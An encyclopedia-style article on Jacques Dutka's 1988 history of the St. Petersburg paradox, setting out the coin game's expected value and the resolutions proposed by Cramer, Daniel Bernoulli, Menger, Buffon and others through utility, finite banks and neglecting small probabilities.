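# Jacques Dutka's 1988 history of the St. Petersburg paradox

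## The St. Petersburg game and Dutka's article

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem about the fair price of a coin game. By the standard rule for pricing games of chance, playing is worth more than any sum of money, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few coins to play. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. Attempts to resolve it gave economics the idea of utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone, which need not be proportional to money. Philosophers still argue over a general form of the problem, which is whether a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain but modest one. In 1988 the American mathematician Jacques Dutka published "On the St. Petersburg paradox", a history of the game and its proposed solutions, in the journal *Archive for History of Exact Sciences*.

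### The game and its expected value

Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on, so that heads on toss k pays 2^(k−1) ducats. The problem is to decide how much Paul should pay to play.

Mathematicians had a rule for such questions. It goes back to 1654, when a French nobleman took his gambling problems to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, and it prices a game at its expected value: multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. The chance that the first heads comes on toss k is 1/2^k, since k−1 tails and then one heads must turn up in that order. Paul's expected value is therefore

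1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/8 + 8 × 1/16 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

Each further toss halves the chance and doubles the prize, so every term is half a ducat. The first n terms add up to n/2, so the sum grows without limit. It takes forty terms to reach twenty ducats, and the fortieth represents a roughly one in 1.1 trillion chance of winning about 550 billion ducats. If Paul pays twenty ducats to play, he loses money in 31 games out of 32, because he wins more than he paid only if the first heads comes on the sixth toss or later.

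Now let the prizes go up by one ducat a toss instead of doubling.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Doubling prize | Adds to expected value | Prize rising by one | Adds to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 1/2 | 5 | 5/32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 512 | 1/2 | 10 | about 0.01 |
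| All tosses | 1 | | infinite | | 2 |

The total of 2 comes from splitting the series into pieces: (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) + (1/4 + 1/8 + …) + (1/8 + …) + … = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The other game has infinite value because its doubling prizes grow as fast as their chances shrink. The lack of a largest prize cannot by itself explain the infinite value, since neither game has one. The two games are hard to tell apart in play, because they pay the same three times out of four and differ by more than a ducat in only one game out of eight. Nicolaus Bernoulli found the discrepancy "most curious". Neugebauer (2010) suggests in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that this remark may have influenced some of the solutions that others later proposed.

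The arithmetic is consistent, since a series can grow without limit, and the problem arises only when someone uses its sum as a price. Anyone who follows the rule must accept whatever price Peter asks, whether a thousand ducats or an entire estate, for a game that pays one ducat half the time. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, called this absurd in 1728, since "no person of good sense, would wish to give 20 ducats". The rule therefore conflicts with a judgement about what sensible people do, and giving up either one removes the conflict. A few writers gave up the judgement. Mattalia (2025), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, counts the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan among those who held that the player would be justified in paying an infinite sum. Most writers have instead tried to change the rule or the game.

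Some evidence supports this judgement. Mattalia asked almost 1,500 students at the University of Turin's School of Economics how many euros they would pay for three versions of the game. For prizes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, business-oriented students offered slightly more than the expected value of 2, and economics-oriented students offered less. For a doubling game that ends without a prize after seven tails, which has an expected value of 3.50, the group averages ranged from 1.54 to 3.38. The averages for the full doubling game were higher but stayed under 8. The exact figures deserve little weight because the students only named a price, but no plausible correction would bring their offers near what the rule allows.

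### From dice in Basel to a journal in St. Petersburg

The St. Petersburg game began as a dice problem. On 9 September 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote from Basel to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, the French author of a treatise on games of chance, and set him five problems, which Montmort printed in his second edition that year. In the fourth, A promises B one crown if a six first comes up on the first throw of an ordinary die, two crowns if on the second, three if on the third, and so on. B's expected value is six crowns. The fifth problem replaces these prizes with four other series: the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16; the tripling series 1, 3, 9, 27; the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25; and the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64. The squares give B an expected value of 66 crowns and the cubes 1,086, but the doubling and tripling prizes give no finite value. The doubling game diverges faster with a die than with a coin,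 because the chance of needing another throw is 5/6 and the prize doubles, making each term of the sum 5/3 of the one before.

Montmort did not take up the challenge, replying in November that one could solve such problems by summing series. In February 1714 Nicolaus told him the sums. Montmort later promised a manuscript on the question, but nobody has found it. He died of smallpox in 1719.

Cramer replaced the dice with a coin in a letter to Nicolaus dated 21 May 1728. This improved the game, because every term of the series became half a ducat and readers could easily see that the sum is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls the dice version "unnecessarily complex". In October 1728 Nicolaus sent the simplified game to his cousin Daniel Bernoulli, a professor at the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg. Daniel drafted an answer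 in 1731, in which Paul weighs the utility of his winnings instead of their amount. Cramer had already offered a similar idea in his letter. The Academy published Daniel's answer in 1738, in a volume of its *Commentarii* that nominally covers 1730 and 1731.

Daniel's paper also confused the record. He describes the last of the problems put to Montmort as a game in which Peter tosses a coin, so some later accounts put the coin in the letter of 1713. A sentence in Carl Boyer's widely read *A History of Mathematics* is more misleading. It reads as if the problem arose in conversations between Daniel and his elder brother, also called Nicolaus, after both had moved to St. Petersburg in 1725. Salov (2014), in *"The Gibbon of Math History". Who Invented the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, checked the biographies and letters and found no sign of such conversations. The brother died in July 1726, and the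 cousin who invented the game never went to St. Petersburg. Salov could not date the letter in which Daniel first heard of the problem from his cousin, but thought that a date after July 1726 would count against Boyer's story. Mattalia dates the letter carrying Cramer's version to 27 October 1728, which fits that conclusion.

Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the French mathematician and co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*, named the problem after the city where the journal that carried it was published. Neugebauer found that d'Alembert, in a memoir of 1768, first writes of the problem in the memoirs of Petersburg and then shortens this to the "Petersburg problem", the term he kept in his later essays.

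### Dutka and his history

Jacques Dutka (1919–2002, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Jacques Dutka*) received his doctorate from Columbia University in 1943. TIME's *Science* (1971) reported that he had calculated the square root of 2 to more than a million digits, using 471 hours of computer time. From 1981 he wrote mainly histories of mathematics, on subjects such as the factorial function and the method of least squares. Most of these appeared in the journal that published his article on the paradox, according to the publication list in the MaRDI portal's *Jacques Dutka*.

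Dutka dedicated the article to the memory of Otto Spiess, with a line adapted from Lucretius about runners who hand on the torch of life. The dedication is fitting because anyone who writes about the years before 1738 depends on Spiess's study of the problem's prehistory. The study gathers the letters between Nicolaus, Montmort, Cramer and Daniel, and was published in 1975 in the collected works of Jakob Bernoulli, Nicolaus's uncle.

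Dutka's 27-page article begins well before the game. According to the review of *On the St. Petersburg paradox* (1993) in zbMATH, a database of reviews of mathematical work, Dutka sketches the early development of probability through Girolamo Cardano, an Italian mathematician writing in 1539, and Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch scientist who set five problems on games of chance. He also covers Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's degrees of certainty and Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies any finite sacrifice on earth. The wager is relevant for its mathematics as well as its date. Pascal multiplied a probability by an infinite prize, while in the coin game every prize is finite and only the sum is infinite.

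Guido Grandi seems out of place on the reviewer's list because he did not study chance. Mathematicians know him for the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. He is probably on the list because Nicolaus Bernoulli corresponded with Leibniz about converging and diverging series in 1712 and 1713, a fact Neugebauer takes from page 20 of the article. If so, Nicolaus was already thinking about diverging series when he wrote to Montmort, and the coin game grew out of the theory of series as well as gambling.

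Dutka's bibliography holds nearly fifty items. For the eighteenth century he used the original publications of Montmort, Daniel Bernoulli, d'Alembert, the naturalist Buffon and Condorcet, along with Leonhard Euler's unfinished paper on the value of games. For the nineteenth he lists Laplace, Poisson and Bertrand, among others. His twentieth-century sources include both economists and probabilists, from John Maynard Keynes and Karl Menger to William Feller and Anders Martin-Löf, whose limit theorem on repeated play had appeared only in 1985. Dutka was careful in his entries and recorded an abridged German version of Bernoulli's paper, without the algebra, in a Hamburg magazine of 1747. Modesti (2024), in *On Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis of Daniel Bernoulli*, describes the German translation of 1896 as the paper's first translation.

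Dutka missed some relevant papers. Salov complains that the standard histories by Menger and by the economist Paul Samuelson overlook a 1925 paper in which the Russian probabilist Aleksandr Khinchin worked out how average winnings behave over many games. Dutka's bibliography omits it too, along with a short 1949 note by the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus. That note was nearly forgotten until Csörgő and Simons (1993) drew attention to it in *On Steinhaus' Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*. By then the bibliography they were compiling for a monograph on the game had more than 340 entries, so a history with fifty has to be very selective.

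### The other surveys

Dutka knew of three earlier surveys of the problem. Emanuel Czuber wrote one for mathematicians in 1882, the 28-page article "Das Petersburger Problem". Samuelson wrote one for economists in 1977, and in 1987 Gérard Jorland contributed a chapter covering 1713 to 1937 to a volume on the history of probability. Dutka could add to Jorland's account mainly the half-century after 1937 and a computer simulation of the game. In *Nicolas Bernoulli as a Statistician*, Sheynin (2017) refers readers to Spiess for the early history and to Jorland and Dutka for later developments, and identifies the simulation as Dutka's own addition.

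The zbMATH reviewer says that the article mentions earlier surveys by Czuber, Samuelson and Jorland, and adds that Jorland's "contains several errors". This complaint could be Dutka's or the reviewer's own, and the reviewer does not identify any of the errors. Sheynin cites Jorland next to Dutka without any warning, as do Csörgő and Simons, and Neugebauer relies on Jorland for several points of history. The charge is too vague to count against Jorland's chapter and cannot safely be attributed to Dutka. Nor can the reviewer's description of Cramer's solution as "unsatisfactory", which may only report Nicolaus's opinion.

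### What later authors took from the article

Most authors who cite Dutka use him as a reference for the general history of the paradox. Hayden and Platt (2009), for example, cite him in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* when they credit early discussions of the game with leading to utility curves. Neugebauer used the article more closely and is the best source on its contents. He gives page references for a handful of Dutka's statements, two of which are judgements. Dutka considers Peter's limited resources to be the most frequently discussed resolution of the paradox (p. 33). He also observes that if Paul plays n games, a fee of ½ log₂(n log₂ n) ducats per game would work as well in the long run as the ½ log₂ n that Feller had proved fair (p. 36).

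The first remark is a count of other people's arguments and the second is a point of mathematics, so neither is a choice among the resolutions. The accounts by Neugebauer, Sheynin and the zbMATH reviewer do not give Dutka's opinion of Cramer's and Daniel Bernoulli's use of utility, Menger's case for bounding utility, or the proposal to ignore very small probabilities. Which resolution he preferred, if any, is undocumented.

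By 2025 the article was well established in the literature. Mattalia lists it with Samuelson's among the classical contributions, and some of its contents circulate without Dutka's name. Mattalia too calls the banker's limited capital perhaps the most frequently offered resolution, and reports a computer simulation of 22,528 games without saying who ran it. The simulation is almost certainly Dutka's, since Neugebauer records that he used a computer to repeat an experiment Buffon described in 1777 eleven times, and Buffon's experiment had 2,048 games, exactly one eleventh of 22,528.

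## Resolutions that limit what the prizes are worth

The usual calculation counts every prize at face value, however large. Two groups of writers reject this step without changing the probabilities. One group argues that a ducat is worth less to Paul the more ducats he already has, and the other that Peter will not have enough ducats to pay the largest prizes.

### Cramer's ceiling and square root

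Cramer made the first argument in the letter of May 1728 that also introduced the coin, which survives in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Mathematicians, he wrote, value money by its quantity, while people of good sense value it by the use they can make of it. The expected value is infinite only because of the enormous prizes for a very late heads, and such a prize would please him no more than 10 or 20 million ducats. For ease of calculation he set the ceiling at 2^24, or 16,777,216. The first 24 prizes lie below it and add half a ducat each. From toss 25 on, every prize counts as 2^24:

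24 × 1/2 + 2^24 × (1/2^25 + 1/2^26 + 1/2^27 + …) = 12 + 1 = 13

The exact ceiling hardly affects the price, since doubling the ceiling adds only half a ducat. Raising it about a thousandfold, to 2^34 ducats, gives a price of 18 ducats.

Cramer did not think the ceiling accurate, because 100 million ducats do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times more. In a postscript he therefore let pleasure grow as the square root of the sum, so that 40 million ducats please twice as much as 10 million. The expected utility is then

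1/2 × √1 + 1/4 × √2 + 1/8 × √4 + 1/16 × √8 + …

Each term is the previous one divided by √2, and the series adds up to 1/(2 − √2), or about 1.71. This is an amount of pleasure, so it has to be converted back into money. The price is the amount of money whose loss would hurt as much as the game can be expected to please. Its square root is 1.71, so the price is about 2.9 ducats, which Cramer thought was closer than 13 to what people would offer.

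In his July reply, Nicolaus Bernoulli objected that ordinary people refuse to pay 20 ducats for the game because they are almost sure to lose, and that they never compare one enormous fortune with another. Cramer answered in September that he had wanted a reason that would persuade him not to pay an infinite sum, and had not tried to guess other people's motives. He added that he could judge for himself how much wealth would content him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero. Nicolaus was right about how people decide, but his objection does not refute Cramer's argument as advice on what to pay.

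### Daniel Bernoulli's moral expectation

Daniel Bernoulli's paper of 1738, translated into French as *Esquisse d'une théorie nouvelle de mesure du sort* (1985), begins with a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet he could reasonably sell it for 9,000, and a very rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Bernoulli concluded that people cannot all value a risk in ducats by the same rule. He calculated the expectation as before, but used the utility of each prize instead of its amount. Cramer had called the result his moral expectation, and economists now call it expected utility.

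Cramer had ignored what the player already owns. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to total wealth, so one ducat adds as much utility for someone with 100 as ten do for someone with 1,000. If x is wealth and u is utility, then du = b dx/x for some constant b, and utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. He counted earning power as wealth, so a beggar who would not give up begging for less than 100 gold pieces has a fortune of 100. He also allowed for exceptions. For example, a prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would.

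Suppose that Paul owns a ducats. The right to play is worth c ducats to him, where

log(a + c) = 1/2 × log(a + 1) + 1/4 × log(a + 2) + 1/8 × log(a + 4) + …

If Paul owns nothing, the right-hand side becomes log 2 × (0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …). The bracket adds up to 1, so c is exactly 2 ducats. Bernoulli gave three other values.

| Paul's wealth in ducats | Value of the game to him |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
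| 10 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 4 |
| 1,000 | about 6 |

Strictly, these are the prices at which Paul should sell a ticket he already holds, since a man with nothing cannot buy one. Bernoulli gave a separate equation for the buying price and noted that the two prices differ little when Paul is rich. He also remarked that Paul would need an immense fortune before he could sensibly pay 20 ducats; by his formula, that fortune is nearly 290 billion ducats.

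Examples outside the coin game support the theory. If two men who each have 100 ducats stake 50 on an even bet, each man's prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so a fair game leaves both worse off. The same reasoning explains why people buy insurance. Suppose a merchant expects goods worth 10,000 roubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer charges 800 roubles to cover them. The premium exceeds the expected loss of 500, but Bernoulli found that the merchant should pay it unless he owns more than 5,043 roubles besides the cargo. The insurer can safely accept the risk if he owns at least 14,243 roubles, so both can gain from the contract.

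These cases support the idea that additional money is worth less to people the more they have, but they do not show that its value follows a logarithm. Neugebauer reports that in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth rejected the logarithm as no less arbitrary than any other curve that flattens as wealth grows. Cramer had made a similar criticism of his own assumptions. He doubted that anyone could find a very reasonable one, and claimed only to have shown that the price need not be infinite.

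Dutka covered these calculations in some detail. Utah State University's teaching page on the paradox cites pages 22 and 23 of his history for Cramer's square root and page 27 for Bernoulli's equation.

### A price that is fair to both players

Daniel sent his cousin Nicolaus a draft in July 1731. Nicolaus replied on 5 April 1732 that the theory was "most ingenious" but did not "solve the knot of the problem". He wanted to know what the player with the advantage in a game justly owes the other for it. He pointed out that two players who stake equal sums on equal terms are playing a fair game, even though by Daniel's theory each would suffer more from losing than he would enjoy winning. A game's fairness therefore cannot depend on pleasure and pain balancing out.

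The objection has force because Daniel's prices depend on who is playing. Peter makes the same promise to every Paul, yet a Paul with ten ducats should pay him about three and a Paul with a thousand should pay about six. A judge asked to name the price could not use either figure without favouring someone. Neugebauer observes that a fair price in Nicolaus's sense has to leave both players indifferent. Daniel's theory gives a price only for Paul. Whatever Paul pays, a long enough run of tails would cost Peter everything he owns, and the logarithm treats that loss as infinitely bad, so Peter will never offer the game if he reasons as Paul does.

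Daniel did not dispute this. At the end of his printed paper, he reported that Nicolaus's letter accepted the theory when a man values his own prospects, but treated the case as different when a third person must decide between two parties. Daniel added that he had drawn the same distinction in his opening paragraphs, which separate the rulings of judges from advice to individuals. The cousins thus agreed that Paul should use moral expectation to decide what to do, but Nicolaus's question about the fair price remained unanswered.

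Nicolaus was less convincing on risk-spreading. Daniel had calculated that a merchant does better to divide his cargo between two ships, and thought that relatives ruined by a debtor's bankruptcy might have lost less by following the same principle. Nicolaus replied that 1,000 coins lent to one dealer with a one-in-ten chance of failing are worth 900, and so are two loans of 500 to two such dealers. Daniel's theory gives a reason for the familiar advice not to put too many eggs in one basket, but the rule of expected value does not, because it rates the two arrangements as equal.

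### Menger's faster prizes

In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed that most of these solutions fail with different prizes. If utility is unbounded, meaning that it has no upper limit, then some coin game with finite prizes has infinite expected utility.

To prove this, let u(x) be the utility of x ducats, and suppose that u has no upper bound. Then for every toss k there is some sum x_k with a utility of at least 2^k. Suppose Peter pays x_k if heads first comes up on toss k. The chance of this is 1/2^k, so each toss adds at least 1/2^k × 2^k = 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. Any certain sum has only a finite utility. The paradox therefore returns, because someone who maximises expected utility must prefer the game to every certain sum.

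Cramer's square root fails if the prizes quadruple instead of doubling. Prizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 ducats have utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which reproduces the original series of halves. The logarithm fails only if the prizes grow much faster. With natural logarithms, prizes of about 2.7, 7.4, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million ducats have utilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the sixth prize is already about 79 trillion. No one could pay such sums for long, but anyone who defends the theory on that ground is no longer explaining the low price by utility and has moved to the second position.

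A ceiling on utility also prevents the problem. If no prize has a utility above M, the expected utility cannot exceed M either, since it is an average of numbers no greater than M. Cramer's first proposal therefore works, although he thought it the less accurate of his two. Buffon's rule works too. He compared a gain with the fortune that includes it, so winning x ducats counts as x/(a + x) to someone who owns a, and this fraction never reaches 1. In their 2010 translation of Buffon's 1777 essays, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca note that his approach resolves Menger's game, while Bernoulli's does not. The economist Kenneth Arrow added in 1971 that utility needs a floor as well, because a game can have losses that grow as fast as Menger's prizes.

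Peters (2011) objects that Menger left out the cost of the ticket, because the loss in logarithmic utility from paying it also becomes infinite as the price approaches Paul's whole fortune. Under logarithmic utility, Paul should therefore still stop at a finite price. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger's proof holds if one compares the game with an arbitrarily large certain payment, which involves no ticket.

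Menger's theorem shows the consequences of holding both that utility has no ceiling and that expected utility should guide every choice. It does not prove that utility has a ceiling, because someone can keep unbounded utility by giving up the expected-utility principle, for instance by ignoring very small chances.

### The bank that cannot pay

The second position sets utility aside and limits the prizes to what Peter can pay. The idea dates back to at least 1730, though histories usually begin with the French mathematician Alexis Fontaine in 1764. In February 1730 Nicolaus Bernoulli told Daniel that he did not agree that considering the other player's wealth could resolve the problem. Daniel defended the method in January 1731 as "very just", arguing that one must know what the other player can pay. Six months later he sent the draft on utility.

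Fontaine assumed that the banker has limited capital and looked for the stake that would make the game fair. Neugebauer credits him with the first version of the game that stops after a fixed number of tosses, which he set at twenty. If Paul receives nothing after twenty tails, this game is worth 20 × 1/2 = 10 ducats.

A more realistic rule lets Peter hand over everything he has when he owes more than he owns. Let his bank hold 2^m ducats. The first m tosses add half a ducat each, as before. If all of them come up tails, which happens with probability 1/2^m, Paul gets 2^m ducats however much longer the game lasts. The prize for toss m + 1 is exactly 2^m, and any later one is too large to pay in full. The price is therefore

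m × 1/2 + 2^m × 1/2^m = m/2 + 1

For m = 24 this gives 13 ducats. For m = 40, a bank of about 1.1 trillion ducats, it gives 21. Siméon Denis Poisson's *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (1837, English translation 2019) contains the solution for banks of any size. In his example, the banker has 100 million francs and the prizes are twice as large as the prizes here. He concluded that nobody should stake 28 francs or more. With the prizes here, the game is worth about 14.2 francs against the same banker.

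The first figure equals Cramer's 13 because the sums are identical, but the reasons for the limit differ. Cramer supposes that Paul would not care about winning more than 2^24 ducats, whereas in the bank's case Paul would care but could not be paid more. Cramer himself mixes these reasons when, after saying that larger sums are all equal to him, he adds "or rather that I am never able to receive more". The Utah State page accordingly presents his ceiling as a limit on what the other player can pay. That reading is understandable but probably wrong, because the rest of the letter is about pleasure.

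Buffon tried to estimate the largest possible bank. If heads first comes on the thirtieth toss, Peter owes 2^29 écus, about 537 million, which Buffon guessed was all the money in France. Paying the prize for the fortieth toss would take 1,024 kingdoms as rich. He first valued the game at 20 écus by counting forty tosses at half an écu each, then struck out the last ten tosses as imaginary and got 15. The formula gives 15.5 for the same bank because under it Paul collects the whole bank when Peter cannot pay in full, while Buffon dropped those prizes entirely. But 15 écus was still too high for Buffon, who had said that no one of common sense would give even ten. He therefore reduced the price further on the ground that money loses value as it accumulates, an argument he had already put to Cramer in 1730.

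Laplace had followed Daniel Bernoulli, so his price for the game depended on Paul's fortune. Poisson thought Peter's ability to pay should set the limit instead. The two methods give nearly the same price when Peter and Paul have equal fortunes.

| Fortune in ducats | Price by Bernoulli's logarithm, if the fortune is Paul's | Price by expected value, if the fortune is Peter's bank |
|---|---|---|
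| 2^10 (1,024) | 5.99 | 6 |
| 2^24 (about 16.8 million) | 12.97 | 13 |
| 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) | 20.97 | 21 |

The logarithm begins to flatten noticeably once a prize is comparable with Paul's wealth, and a bank with the same wealth runs out of money at about that point. A low price for the coin game is therefore little reason to favor one explanation over the other. Separating them would require varying Paul's wealth and the bank's independently.

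### Whether a finite bank solves the problem

The finite bank became a popular resolution, and Dutka thought it the most discussed. Mattalia names Eugène Catalan, Emanuel Czuber, Alfred Pringsheim and Richard von Mises among those who adopted it after Poisson. Some supporters go further and say that the game is self-contradictory, because Peter promises sums that nobody has.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand replied in 1889 that Peter can always write a note for what he owes, even if he is insolvent. This answers the charge of contradiction, since the players can finish the game and record the debt, whatever its size. It does less to restore the infinite price, because a note for a trillion ducats from a man who owns a thousand is worth at most a thousand to Paul. Bertrand also proposed paying in grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen, but halving the unit of payment adds only 1 to m,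 and so only half of the new, smaller unit to the price. Neugebauer gives a modern version in which a central bank can print money without limit. Peter could then pay any nominal sum, but each issue would dilute the money that others hold, and Paul could never buy more than the economy contains.

Nicolaus Bernoulli's letter of 1730 contains a better objection. He supposed that A is obliged to play once and asked what A must pay B to be released without playing. Assuming a finite bank gives an answer, but the answer depends on A's fortune. A man with 1,024 ducats would pay six and a man with 2^40 would pay 21, although both made the same promise. Daniel's theory makes the value depend on B's wealth instead, and Nicolaus later found that unacceptable as an account of fairness.

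The economist John Maynard Keynes objected in 1921 that no sane Paul would pay the expected value "even with an honest Peter". If he was right, doubts about Peter's solvency cannot be the reason for refusing. The experimental evidence is mixed. The formula gives an offer of eight ducats for a bank of 2^14, or 16,384, and students might well doubt that their lecturer had more than that. The low offers that Mattalia collected for the full game are therefore compatible with a finite bank. But in his seven-toss game the largest prize was only 64 euros, which a lecturer could easily pay, and the offers were still too low.

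Assuming a finite bank gives a correct and modest expected value for any game that someone could really offer for money. Peter would need 2^1998 ducats before the game was worth a thousand to Paul under the expected value rule. But this assumption replaces the original game with a different one. If Paul may assume that Peter can pay every prize, the rule still justifies paying any price to play. The solution also requires a prize with a known supply. In Pascal's wager the prize is happiness in heaven, and nobody can estimate how much of that is available.

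## Resolutions that ignore small chances or average over many games

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution kept the prizes but changed the probabilities. In February 1714 he wrote to Montmort that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they promise a great gain. Eighteenth-century authors called such an event morally impossible, and later writers call its probability negligible. The idea came from Nicolaus's uncle Jakob, who wanted magistrates to decide how much certainty a judge may treat as complete. Neugebauer recounts that Jakob gave 99/100 and 999/1,000 as examples. Other writers kept both the prizes and the probabilities, and priced a long series of games instead of a single game.

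### Nicolaus Bernoulli's five terms

Nicolaus worked out a price in his July 1728 letter to Cramer. He began with a man who refuses to pay 20 ducats because he feels sure of winning less. The next prize above 20 is 32 ducats, for heads on the sixth toss, and the chance of winning 32 or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. If the man treats a chance of 1/32 as zero, he must also ignore the prize of 16 ducats, which has the same chance, and the game is worth 2 ducats to him. If he ignores only chances smaller than 1/32, he counts five prizes, each contributing half a ducat to the expected value, and the game is worth 2½ ducats.

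Nicolaus gave Daniel this second figure in 1732 but conceded that the reasoning was "not too exact". He had already told Cramer that nobody can say precisely where negligible probabilities begin, since there is no reason to ignore a chance of 1/100 but not 1/99.

The calculation is also circular, because its cut-off comes from the refusal it is meant to explain. By the same reasoning, a man who refuses to pay 10 ducats should value the game at 2, and a man who refuses to pay 40 should value it at 3. A cut-off can explain these refusals only if it comes from outside the game.

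### D'Alembert, Buffon and the mortality tables

D'Alembert questioned the probabilities. He argued that a very long run of tails is possible in mathematics but does not happen in nature, and that heads becomes more likely after several tails. This would make the late prizes rarer than the usual calculation assumes, but a fair coin is as likely to land tails after fourteen tails as on the first toss. D'Alembert did not claim to have found the right price. In *Refutation of the Errors of d'Alembert* (1801), Josef Nikolaus Windish-Grätz offered a solution to a problem that he said d'Alembert had judged insoluble.

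Buffon used mortality tables to set his cut-off for negligible probabilities. Gurvich and Naumova (2022), in *Supercentenarian paradox*, quote Dutka's account of Buffon's reasoning. A 56-year-old man who believes he is healthy ignores the possibility that he will die within the next 24 hours, although the odds against this in the tables are only 10,189 to 1. Buffon concluded that people may disregard any probability of 1/10,000 or less.

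The chance that heads first comes up on toss 13 is 1/8,192, and on toss 14 it is 1/16,384. Under Buffon's rule, therefore, only the first thirteen prizes count. Each adds half a ducat, so the price is 6.5 ducats. According to Mattalia, Daniel Bernoulli approved of the idea but preferred a threshold of 1/100,000, and the French mathematician Émile Borel later used 1/1,000,000.

| Author | Threshold | Last toss that counts | Price in ducats |
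|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1/32 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Buffon | 1/10,000 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1/100,000 | 16 | 8 |
| Borel | 1/1,000,000 | 19 | 9.5 |

The exact threshold hardly matters when the prizes double. Borel's is a hundred times smaller than Buffon's but adds only three ducats to the price. The threshold matters a great deal when the prizes grow faster. If they quadruple each time, Buffon's threshold gives a price of about 4,096 ducats and Daniel's about 32,768. Ignoring small chances still makes every such price finite, but even the lower one is absurd, because Paul would win less than 4,096 ducats in 63 games out of 64.

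Buffon's argument from mortality is weak too. His tables cover the sick as well as the healthy, so a healthy man's risk was lower than the figure Buffon used. A daily risk of 1 in 10,190 also adds up to about a 3.5% chance of dying within a year, which a man with a family to support would be unwise to ignore. In *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background*, Sheynin (2018) objects to any single threshold. He thinks 1/10,000 is too strict for many everyday purposes, but far too lax for predicting a collision with a large asteroid.

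The threshold for ignoring small chances could be lowered when more is at stake, but this solves the problem only if the threshold falls more slowly than the prizes rise. In the coin game, the chances halve whenever the prize doubles, so a threshold that also halves can make every toss count, and the price is then infinite again.

### The fourteen-toss objection

If someone tosses a coin fourteen times, each possible sequence has a probability of 1/16,384, which is below Buffon's threshold. Anyone who applied his rule to each sequence separately would have to regard all of them as impossible, even though one must occur.

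One repair is to add up the chances of all results that pay the same amount before comparing them with the threshold. This leaves Buffon's price unchanged, because each prize in the coin game comes from only one sequence of tosses, but the repaired rule fails if the prizes change slightly. Suppose Peter tosses a coin fourteen times and pays Paul 100 ducats, plus a bonus of less than a ducat that differs for each sequence. Every exact payment has a negligible chance, so the rule values the game at nothing, although Paul is certain to receive at least 100 ducats.

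The rule works better if it uses the chance of winning at least a given amount. Paul is certain to win at least 100 ducats, so the rule then counts that amount in full. In the coin game, the chance of reaching toss 14 is 1/8,192 and that of reaching toss 15 is 1/16,384, so Buffon's threshold keeps fourteen prizes instead of thirteen and the price rises to 7 ducats. This version avoids the objection, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

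### Whether people ignore small chances

Nicolaus also meant his rule to describe how people decide. In three experiments, Neugebauer asked people to bid for versions of the game that stopped after different numbers of tosses. Beyond a fairly short game, extra tosses did not raise the bids, and he concluded that people ignore the smallest chances. In his introduction, he puts the cut-off at 1/64 in one place and 1/16 in another, while Mattalia gives it as 1/32, Nicolaus's figure. The uncertainty is understandable, since each extra toss adds only half a euro to the expected value and the bids vary.

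Mattalia's own survey does not support his conclusion that people treat chances as small as 1/128 as zero. On average, his students offered €3.08 for the game that ends after seven tosses and €5.08 for the full game. The two games differ only if the first seven tosses are all tails, which has a 1/128 chance of happening. Students who ignored chances that small would have offered the same for both games, but all four groups offered more for the full game. The students named hypothetical prices for both games in the same survey, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

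### Condorcet and Buffon's 2,048 games

Condorcet questioned whether expected value applies to a single game. Sheynin cites a memoir printed in 1784 in which Condorcet remarked that even an infinite game is only one trial, and that a probabilistic treatment requires many games. In most games of chance, average winnings settle near the expected value over many rounds, which is a good reason to use that value as the price, but a person who plays once has no average to rely on.

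The mathematician Hans Freudenthal repeated the point in 1951 and suggested that the players draw lots before each game to decide who pays the other for the right to play. Any price would then be fair between them, since each would have the same chance of being Paul, but drawing lots would not determine what the price should be.

Mattalia attributes two other views to Condorcet, without page references: that the game is contradictory because nobody can pay an infinite sum, and that one may neglect small probabilities. Condorcet could consistently have held all three views, but the remark about single trials is the best documented, since Sheynin gives the page and Dutka's bibliography lists the same memoir.

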